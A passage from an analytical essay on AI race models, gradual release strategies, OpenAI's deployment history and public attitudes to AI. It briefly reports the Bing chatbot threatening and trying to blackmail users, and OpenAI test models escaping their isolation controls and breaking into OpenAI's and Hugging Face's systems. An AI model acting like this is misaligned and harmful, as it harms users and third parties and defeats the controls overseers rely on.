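where *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

When luck matters more, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain little by undercutting each other, while states that learn they are far apart still compete less. Even in a very decisive race, public information may add little risk. For the same enmity and *μ*, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which in effect make *m* infinite, give a 49 per cent chance of disaster under both private and public information.

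Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, two of which resemble the dispute over AI releases. In 1957 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress. After the launch of Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave priority to a delayed American project, and the country put up its first satellite four months later. Google was in a similar position in 2022, when it sped up a slow-moving project of its own after a rival's public success. The other case favours disclosure. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds by 1959. The Americans hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might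 have prevented that race.

I would be stretching these cases to call them tests of the model, though.

The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead in missiles, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The model doesn't explain why a leader would do that. Secrecy has also worked in at least one case, when South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and no rival raced to match them.

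Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and the work had become secret and urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology builds on an existing one. By that reasoning, the AI race is more decisive now than in 2022, because companies can predict the results of a larger training run much better. Yet the leading laboratories keep overtaking one another, which suggests that small leads do little to determine who wins in the market for AI products. Small leads might matter a great deal in a race to build AI that improves itself. News of a rival's progress would then be fairly harmless among companies competing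 for subscribers, but more dangerous among companies that expect the winner to take everything.

### When disclosure lowers the risk

In these models, disclosure helps most when it reveals a wide gap, when small leads don't decide the race, and when competitors can tolerate losing. It also helps when competitors would otherwise overestimate how far ahead a rival is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, presumably because a desperate laggard has little to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one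 kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact requires both sides to know roughly who is ahead.

Competitors also have to believe what they hear about each other's progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries could each think they were stronger and go to war. A public release removes some of this uncertainty because rivals can try the model themselves, but it reveals only the released model's abilities. If a company keeps a much stronger model for internal use, the release may falsely reassure rivals or leave them guessing how far ahead the company is.

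### Sharing abilities and sharing methods

In the race models discussed so far, teams learn how capable a rival is without becoming more capable themselves. A real release often teaches them something useful too. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several things a developer can be open about, including its scientific methods and code, its models' capabilities, its safety techniques and its goals.

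Bostrom's main worry is openness about methods and code. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the front. He considers this crowding more important than any general speeding-up of AI, which he expects to be modest. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful competitor pass to do it. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With more competitors near the front, at least one is likelier to go ahead without the safeguards.

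He is less certain whether openness about capabilities is good. It helps governments and others plan, and better forecasts of the danger could bring more money for safety work, but he notes that it worsens the race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also considers openness about goals generally good, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, which corresponds to a lower *e* in the race model.

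On this scale, DeepSeek's R1 was a far more open release than ChatGPT because its method was also public. In the two-team model with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent if publishing the leader's method cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2. Revealing only the size of the lead would not change the risk if both teams already knew it.

Bostrom also thinks openness does less harm early on, when the information would spread anyway before AI became dangerous. A developer could start open and become secretive later. But a developer that keeps that option can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and being able to make that promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

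### An experiment with an AI race

The models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) instead reports how people behaved. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and in every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

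A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

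These maximums should have strongly affected how often participants chose Unsafe. Over an average race of nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe against someone who always chose Safe could expect about 109 units in the 10 per cent treatment, 49 in the 60 per cent treatment and 12 in the 90 per cent treatment. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time in the three treatments, respectively.

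The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The difference between 60 and 90 per cent was practically nil (an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of −0.03). The 10 per cent treatment differed from the others by a little over 0.3, a small to moderate effect, but the lower risk may not explain the whole difference. The researchers added this treatment later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries, with about 69 per cent from South Africa compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment.

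The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had chosen it in the previous round as after the rival had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In a model that allows for this, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

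The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

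The experiment can't show whether knowing a rival's progress makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and saw its progress, choices and accumulated risk. A setback also hurt only the reckless winner, not everyone, as a disaster does in the race models. The experiment does suggest that people copy what they see a competitor do about safety. If a launch reveals that a company skipped its tests, others may skip theirs, but a company that visibly takes its time might make caution easier for its rivals.

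### What a product launch adds

ChatGPT alarmed Google more by threatening its search business than by its technology. In a race model, this is more a rise in enmity than a gain in information. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because competitors are bitter rivals or because losing would harm them greatly. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent, even if nobody learns anything new about anyone's capability.

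A launch can also draw in new competitors, but each of these models fixes the number of teams in advance. The table still gives an idea of the danger. With public information, the chance of disaster rises from 23 per cent with two teams to 45 per cent with five. With private information, extra teams can make the race safer if *μ* is high enough, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against many others. But a popular launch makes the leaders' abilities public while also attracting newcomers.

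The models also assume that everyone is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing might make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but that the country's own conduct influences whether its opponent races. A launch that looks like a bid for dominance could start a race between countries that would otherwise not race, a risk that the table leaves out.

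A launch can also discourage recklessness, because outsiders who use the product may discover that its developer neglected safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes this possibility in a game very similar to the one in the experiment. Suppose customers abandon a careless developer once it is exposed. With the experiment's payoffs, a careless developer facing a careful rival then earns less per round than it would by being careful if the chance of exposure is above 58 per cent. But an exposed developer loses only its income along the way and can still win the final prize, so exposure hardly matters when the prize is huge and close. In that case, if careless developers are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, competition favours carelessness for any risk of disaster up to about 78 per cent, although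 society would be better off with careful development whenever the risk is above 33 per cent. Public scrutiny should therefore restrain companies that depend on selling today's products more than companies that care mainly about reaching superintelligence first.

Regulators could do more than customers. Suppose a law kept both teams in the original model from choosing a safety level below 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader could then choose 0.7 without losing, because the other team could not go below 0.5 to overtake it. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 per cent, a larger change than making information private produces anywhere in the table. A launch that led to such a law could make the race safer overall, even if it also raised the stakes and brought in competitors, but only if the law took effect before a team won.

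## The argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt

In the race models, a legal minimum of safety does more good than secrecy. But legislators rarely regulate what they have never seen, and defenders of release begin their argument with this point. They say powerful AI is coming, so people should meet it in weak versions first, while mistakes do less harm. They also argue that real use exposes harms the developer's tests missed, that several small changes are easier to absorb than one large one, and that wide access spreads knowledge and power beyond a few companies. In their view, trying a model also convinces people of things about it that no report could. OpenAI has been developing this argument in public since 2019, and what it means by "gradual" has changed in that time.

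### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of coherent text, but released only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named fake news, impersonation and automated spam as dangers. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

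In May OpenAI gave the name "staged release" to its plan to publish a family of models one at a time, so that people could judge the effects of each before the next came out. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Its staff watched forums known for disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, apparently prompted by press coverage, but no sign of large-scale misuse. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that the last step added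 little risk. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, well short of the 99.9 per cent that OpenAI thought a working system might need.

GPT-2's release is mixed evidence that people learn things from using a model that they can't learn from reports. Most of what OpenAI learned about the dangers came from experiments by its partners and its own staff, which a restricted release would also have allowed. Public use mainly showed that nobody was doing much harm, but it revealed more about the benefits. In February OpenAI had expected writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. By the summer a developer had used GPT-2 to build Deep TabNine, which completes computer code. Programming wasn't on OpenAI's list, and it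 has since become one of the most important uses of language models. However, the developer was a former OpenAI intern, so the discovery didn't come from a complete outsider.

Withholding GPT-2 didn't stop competitors from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. But OpenAI's example influenced what some of them published. Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated.

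Opinions differed at the time. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI turned the idea into a general strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from early 2023. It wrote that it had to keep deploying less powerful systems so that the world would have more than one chance to get things right. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and downsides, adjust the economy and pass regulation. It added that planning without that experience would be very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

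In the essay, published about two months after Google's code red, OpenAI also conceded that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms. If the balance shifted, OpenAI wrote, it would significantly change its plans. It therefore accepted that its critics' main worry could in principle outweigh the case for release. It didn't say what would show that the balance had shifted, or who would decide.

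By the winter of 2022–23, "gradual" release no longer meant what it had in 2019, when OpenAI had finished GPT-2 but released it more slowly than it could have. ChatGPT, the new Bing and GPT-4 all came out within fifteen weeks that winter. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for testing, but nobody waited for users to get used to one product before launching the next.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, gave the company's reasons for the change. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It wrote that developers could then prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which was "the approach we took for GPT-2". It now saw AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

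Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and called this a rewriting of history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He was more worried about the lesson OpenAI drew, because if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wants to delay a model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping".

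The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The reasons they give for the delay are the risk of misuse and uncertainty about that risk, and they don't mention a leap to AGI. OpenAI's version has some basis, because the delay was partly for practice. By November larger models were available elsewhere, and OpenAI kept to its schedule to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. But it can make sense to practise for stronger models without expecting one to arrive suddenly.

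Altman has since moved halfway towards Brundage's position. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) credits GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, but still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". He also says OpenAI was worried because it wasn't sure what the effects would be. That uncertainty was a good reason for caution in February 2019, and the small effects that followed don't change that.

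### Harms that testing misses

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a clearer example than GPT-2 of a fault discovered in public. Within weeks of its launch, it was threatening users. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2023) recalls that it even tried to blackmail them, though it harmed nobody and people laughed it off. He guesses that Microsoft skipped some of the training that OpenAI would have done. If he is right, millions of users found a problem that a more careful company could have found itself.

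Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Learning from real-world harm means somebody suffers it first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and, above all, on whether anyone can undo it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the most forceful version of this objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's views. The response agrees that science needs evidence, but says that if an experiment is likely to kill everyone, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". OpenAI hopes that increasingly capable AI will help to control still more capable AI. The response objects that a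 system able to solve that problem may also be able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how capable a system must be to do either, or whether the two levels are far apart. It argues that a company making such a system should have to show that it is safe, instead of asking critics to show that it is dangerous.

OpenAI can answer that it deploys weak models so that serious mistakes happen early, when people can recover from them. It has also written that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The defence of early deployment works for ChatGPT, which couldn't have done anything irreversible on the scale MIRI fears, but not for the first model that could, because a series of harmless releases is poor evidence about a system with new abilities.

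Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for the models of that time, but only if OpenAI also uses it to work out when to stop. He distinguishes between models that a company can still withdraw and models whose weights it has published. GPT-2 belonged to the second group, so OpenAI could have refused to publish the next of its four versions but could not have taken back any it had already released.

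Learning about a model's risks may also need to start before deployment. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a 2026 policy paper from OpenAI, describes a test of its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack. Because an internal test caused the harm, even a policy of never releasing models would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI did learn something from the incident that it had not learned from ordinary customers.

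### Small steps without time between them

Alexander thinks OpenAI's argument supports a different policy from the one OpenAI follows. A company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release a model, wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release another. By early 2023 nobody had partly adapted to ChatGPT, let alone fully. He writes that OpenAI was gradualist only in that it didn't do years of research in secret and then publish everything at once.

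He also sets out how OpenAI's defenders might reply. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can use that lead to slow down only once, and two extra years will be worth more when researchers have dangerous systems to study. Fast progress now may also leave less of an overhang for later. A frightening but limited accident might also make governments and companies cooperate, and it would be better for that to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

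Alexander doubts that the plan will work. OpenAI's leads had lasted only months, so it might have no lead left to use. Safety researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also relies on companies starting to show restraint just when their products are most valuable.

He was right about the leads, since by 2026 the top companies were overtaking one another every few weeks. His second doubt looks weaker now if Amodei is right that researchers learn far more from current models than they did from those of 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI did show some restraint in the autumn of 2026, but they slowed some of their work by weeks rather than the two years in the example.

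The size of the change between releases matters as well as the time between them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. GPT-2's release in four sizes came close to that. Trager wasn't convinced that OpenAI's later systems would differ so little. Mowshowitz lists several that felt like leaps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1.

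The MIRI author points out that forecasters call progress "continuous," the word OpenAI uses, when it follows the existing trend, and that a trend can be smooth and still extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. If so, society would go through centuries' worth of change in a short time, however many steps it came in.

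### Access, power and profit

In 2023 OpenAI argued that wide access would bring more and better research, decentralize power and let more people contribute ideas. Altman made this central to *Our principles* (April 2026), which describes a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which control is decentralized among people. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes an October interview in which he said the world should accept some bad things happening in exchange for AI's benefits and broad public access.

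However, access gives users only limited power. The Decoder noted that Altman contrasts a few powerful companies with many empowered users but leaves out the possibility of a market with many competing providers. By his account, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still call itself decentralizing. A subscriber can do a great deal with a model, but the company sets the price and the rules and decides whether to keep a better model for itself. Publishing the weights would transfer much more power to users.

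OpenAI has concluded that some people should get access to AI hacking capabilities before others. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, which the company calls Critical, and OpenAI planned stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI's policy paper on cybersecurity describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same tools. This is an argument for staged release in the 2019 sense, in which the developer chooses the order in which people get access.

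A company that sells AI has an obvious commercial interest in the theory that selling AI makes the world safer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement felt like marketing. Alexander compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling until then. Mowshowitz, whose criticism is milder, considers iterative deployment primarily a business decision and thinks the safety case supported it in 2025 more or less by coincidence.

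The argument may still be correct even though it is convenient, and Mowshowitz agreed with its conclusion for the time being. Cases where safety and business interests conflict are more informative. Under the theory, developers should pause between releases, which costs money, and OpenAI didn't do so in 2023. In September 2026, however, it interrupted the training and evaluation of its strongest models. Altman had said that month that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI later complained that it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, which is some evidence that the decision wasn't purely commercial.

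### Believing what one has tried

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman calls iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions ever, because releasing early versions lets people "form intuitions". In an August 2026 interview, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026) gives in Chinese, he praised Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shop company Shopify, for writing software and trying out models himself. Altman thought this put Lütke six to eight months ahead of other chief executives in understanding AI, and that executives who leave the experiments to their staff never get a feel for it. Lütke is an enthusiastic user of OpenAI's products and Altman sells them, so the anecdote comes from an interested party, but most people who have learned to use a complicated tool will find it plausible that using AI directly helps people understand it.

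OpenAI has also described how little most people learn this way. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that three years after ChatGPT, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how people used it and what it could do was "immense". So hundreds of millions of people had tried the technology without noticing much of its progress. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe in 2023 learned how well it wrote recipes then, but would have to try a later model on something difficult to judge it, and few people have a reason to.

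Knowing what a tool can do doesn't always change behaviour either. In the same interview, Altman admitted that he still works through his email and to-do lists much as he did twenty years ago, although his company's product should have changed that.

### Christiano's case for sharing information

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argues that groups that test whether AI models could be dangerous should publish their tests, their results and frank descriptions of what models do well and badly, even though this may attract more investment in AI. He wrote it at the request of one such group, ARC Evals.

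Christiano first argues that underestimating AI increases its risks. Developers spend too little on precautions, such as protecting a model from thieves, because they don't realize how much harm it could do. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments act late because they respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. Ignorance also makes reckless policies easier to defend. Christiano thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

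He weighs this against the harm from acceleration, which he estimates in days. He considers investment in language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He guesses that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because somebody would have found the easy improvements anyway. He would accept any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guesses that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers and governments can then do more with it. On these estimates, the world loses one day now and gains half a day worth twice as much later, so it breaks even. If the later slowdown is 0, the world only loses the day, and if it is 0.9 days, the world gains much more than it loses.

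If speeding up AI breaks even, it needn't count heavily against publishing something useful when it is only a side effect. That still isn't a reason to speed up AI on purpose, and Christiano says he would hesitate to do so. He also expects the side effect to be small, because the people most eager to build AI already know what their models can do and are running short of chips and trained staff, so more excitement adds little. He doubts that secrecy protects many ideas for long either. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently thought of having a model reason step by step. For these reasons, his wild guess is that the benefits are five to ten times the costs. On that guess, if better information lowered the risk by 20 per cent, the acceleration would raise it by only 2 to 4 per cent.

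His argument depended partly on his expectation that people would build agents from steps that humans can follow, which would make them fairly safe. One commenter thought developers would instead train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect, but still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task without naming the model.

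The figures are guesses, as Christiano says. The estimate in the tens of per cent is the more uncertain one, because it assumes that people who understand the danger will do something useful about it. His reasons for expecting little acceleration fit Google's reaction to ChatGPT, but they are a stronger argument for publishing test results than for launching products.

### When models outrun institutions

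Suppose AI gains 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and institutions need two years to respond to a model after the public first sees it. The table compares four ways of developing and releasing models. The last column gives the gap between the best public model and the best model institutions have responded to.

| | Points gained per year | Size of each step | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
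| Full speed, release every three months | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Full speed, release every two years | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Half speed, release every three months | 5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| One small step, then a two-year wait | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The distance is the speed of progress multiplied by the time institutions need. Frequent releases make each shock smaller, which is an advantage over keeping models secret and then releasing them all at once. But they don't help institutions catch up, which requires slower progress or quicker institutions. The last row is roughly Alexander's proposal. No company follows it alone because a developer that did would need eight years to make the progress a rival at full speed makes in one.

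Something like this has already happened. OpenAI released GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 between ChatGPT's launch and California's SB 53. Progress has since sped up. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's chief scientist for how well the company's models predict text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 in 2022. The score fell by less than 0.10 by the end of 2025, then reached 0.73 for an unreleased model in 2026, which is at least five times the earlier pace. The same drop in score needn't mean the same gain in ability, but institutions that were already falling behind are unlikely to be catching up now.

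Defenders of release can reply that some institutions, such as security teams repairing their software, respond within weeks and gain a lot from seeing each model early. They can also argue that a well-written law can cover future models, as SB 53 does with its computing threshold, so legislators don't have to start again with each release. On their view, the calculation is too pessimistic wherever lessons carry over from one model to the next, especially where progress is as continuous as OpenAI believes.

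Altman also replies by pointing to inertia. When GPT-4 came out, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly, but in the August interview he said he had underestimated how much people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He was rather glad of this, because it makes the transition slower and smoother. Inertia protects people from abrupt changes at work, but it slows protective measures just as much, and criminals and AI laboratories may adopt a new model long before a hospital or a ministry does.

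In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI conceded that society may not be able to adapt in the normal way if superintelligence develops at a speed humanity has never seen. It contrasted this with a future in which AI spreads like earlier technologies and ordinary policy works. If normal adaptation fails, it wrote, typical regulation probably won't do much either, and governments and developers will have to coordinate closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document why a frontier model is safe before they continue certain kinds of training. Developers would need this evidence before the model was finished, when there would be no users to learn from.

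In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This is close to the schedule Alexander proposed in 2023, but OpenAI also wants the other laboratories to accept the limits and still thinks it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

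## What the public, governments and institutions did after the releases

The case for gradual release assumes that people use the time between models to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation as a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, look for possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. A society can get stuck at any step.

In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack a country's critical infrastructure. Governments can make such an attack harder to attempt by agreeing to track and prosecute these groups across borders (avoidance). If the target is the power grid, its operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their software so that the attack fails (defence). If the power goes out anyway, a hospital with a backup generator keeps running, and a city that has practised restarting its grid recovers sooner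 (remedy). Some of this depends on access to recent models, because an operator looking for flaws wants tools as good as the attacker's, but other measures, such as buying a generator, don't require any experience with AI.

Knowing about a danger often isn't enough to make societies act on it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They suggest that known remedies go unused because the groups involved lack a shared understanding, because institutions lack the money or skill, or because countries fail to coordinate. Attention, understanding and effective action therefore need separate evidence.

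### Worry after ChatGPT

Few surveys asked the same question before and after ChatGPT's release. The most useful series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which asked American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age.

| Per cent of US adults | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
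|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Under-30s more concerned than excited | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT went online, when most people had yet to try it, so it serves as a baseline. It is a better one than the 2021 survey, which used slightly different wording. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months, after barely moving in the year before. ChatGPT probably contributed to this rise, but those months also included the Bing chatbot's threats, GPT-4 and public warnings of extinction from prominent researchers. The survey can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings.

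Overall public concern about AI has hardly changed since the summer of 2023, although the models have improved greatly. This suggests that new releases have not each raised fresh alarm. Concern kept rising only among adults under 30. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. They may be reacting to the job market more than to any particular model.

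Attitudes to AI can also improve while companies keep releasing models. Semafor reported that 31 per cent of Americans in a 2025 poll by Gallup and Bentley University thought AI did more harm than good. The share rose to nearly 40 per cent in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes.

A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. In February, the figure had been 63 per cent on a similar question, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

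Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The wording still mattered, because many people choose a middle answer when they can, and Pew offered one. Roser also cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which seems a little strong because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when a pollster has just brought up human survival.

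Americans are unusually worried about AI. Jungco (2025), in *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*, reports that nearly half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 per cent across 25 countries. People in most of those countries could use the same chatbots, so the releases alone don't determine how worried a country becomes.

### What people learned from using the models

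Use of AI has grown. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI daily in their private lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who never did so fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent.

It is much less clear whether these users understand AI better, because the surveys measure habits and feelings rather than knowledge. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that familiarity was rising as people knowingly used AI tools at scale for the first time, but remained uneven. More than three years into public releases, a slight majority in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, said AI had developed faster than they expected. This counts against the hope that regular contact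 with new models gives people a good sense of where the technology is going.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Using AI may teach people about its dangers, or people in rich countries may be more afraid because they have more office jobs to lose.

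Trying an early model can also mislead people by reassuring them about later ones. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that companies like his expected AI to transform society within a few years, but people who judged it by what it could do at the time saw something more like a new consumer app. He writes that this made it hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. In 2024, when chatbots had been on sale for over a year, he told Perrigo that he couldn't credibly warn officials of a clear and present danger.

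### The first government responses

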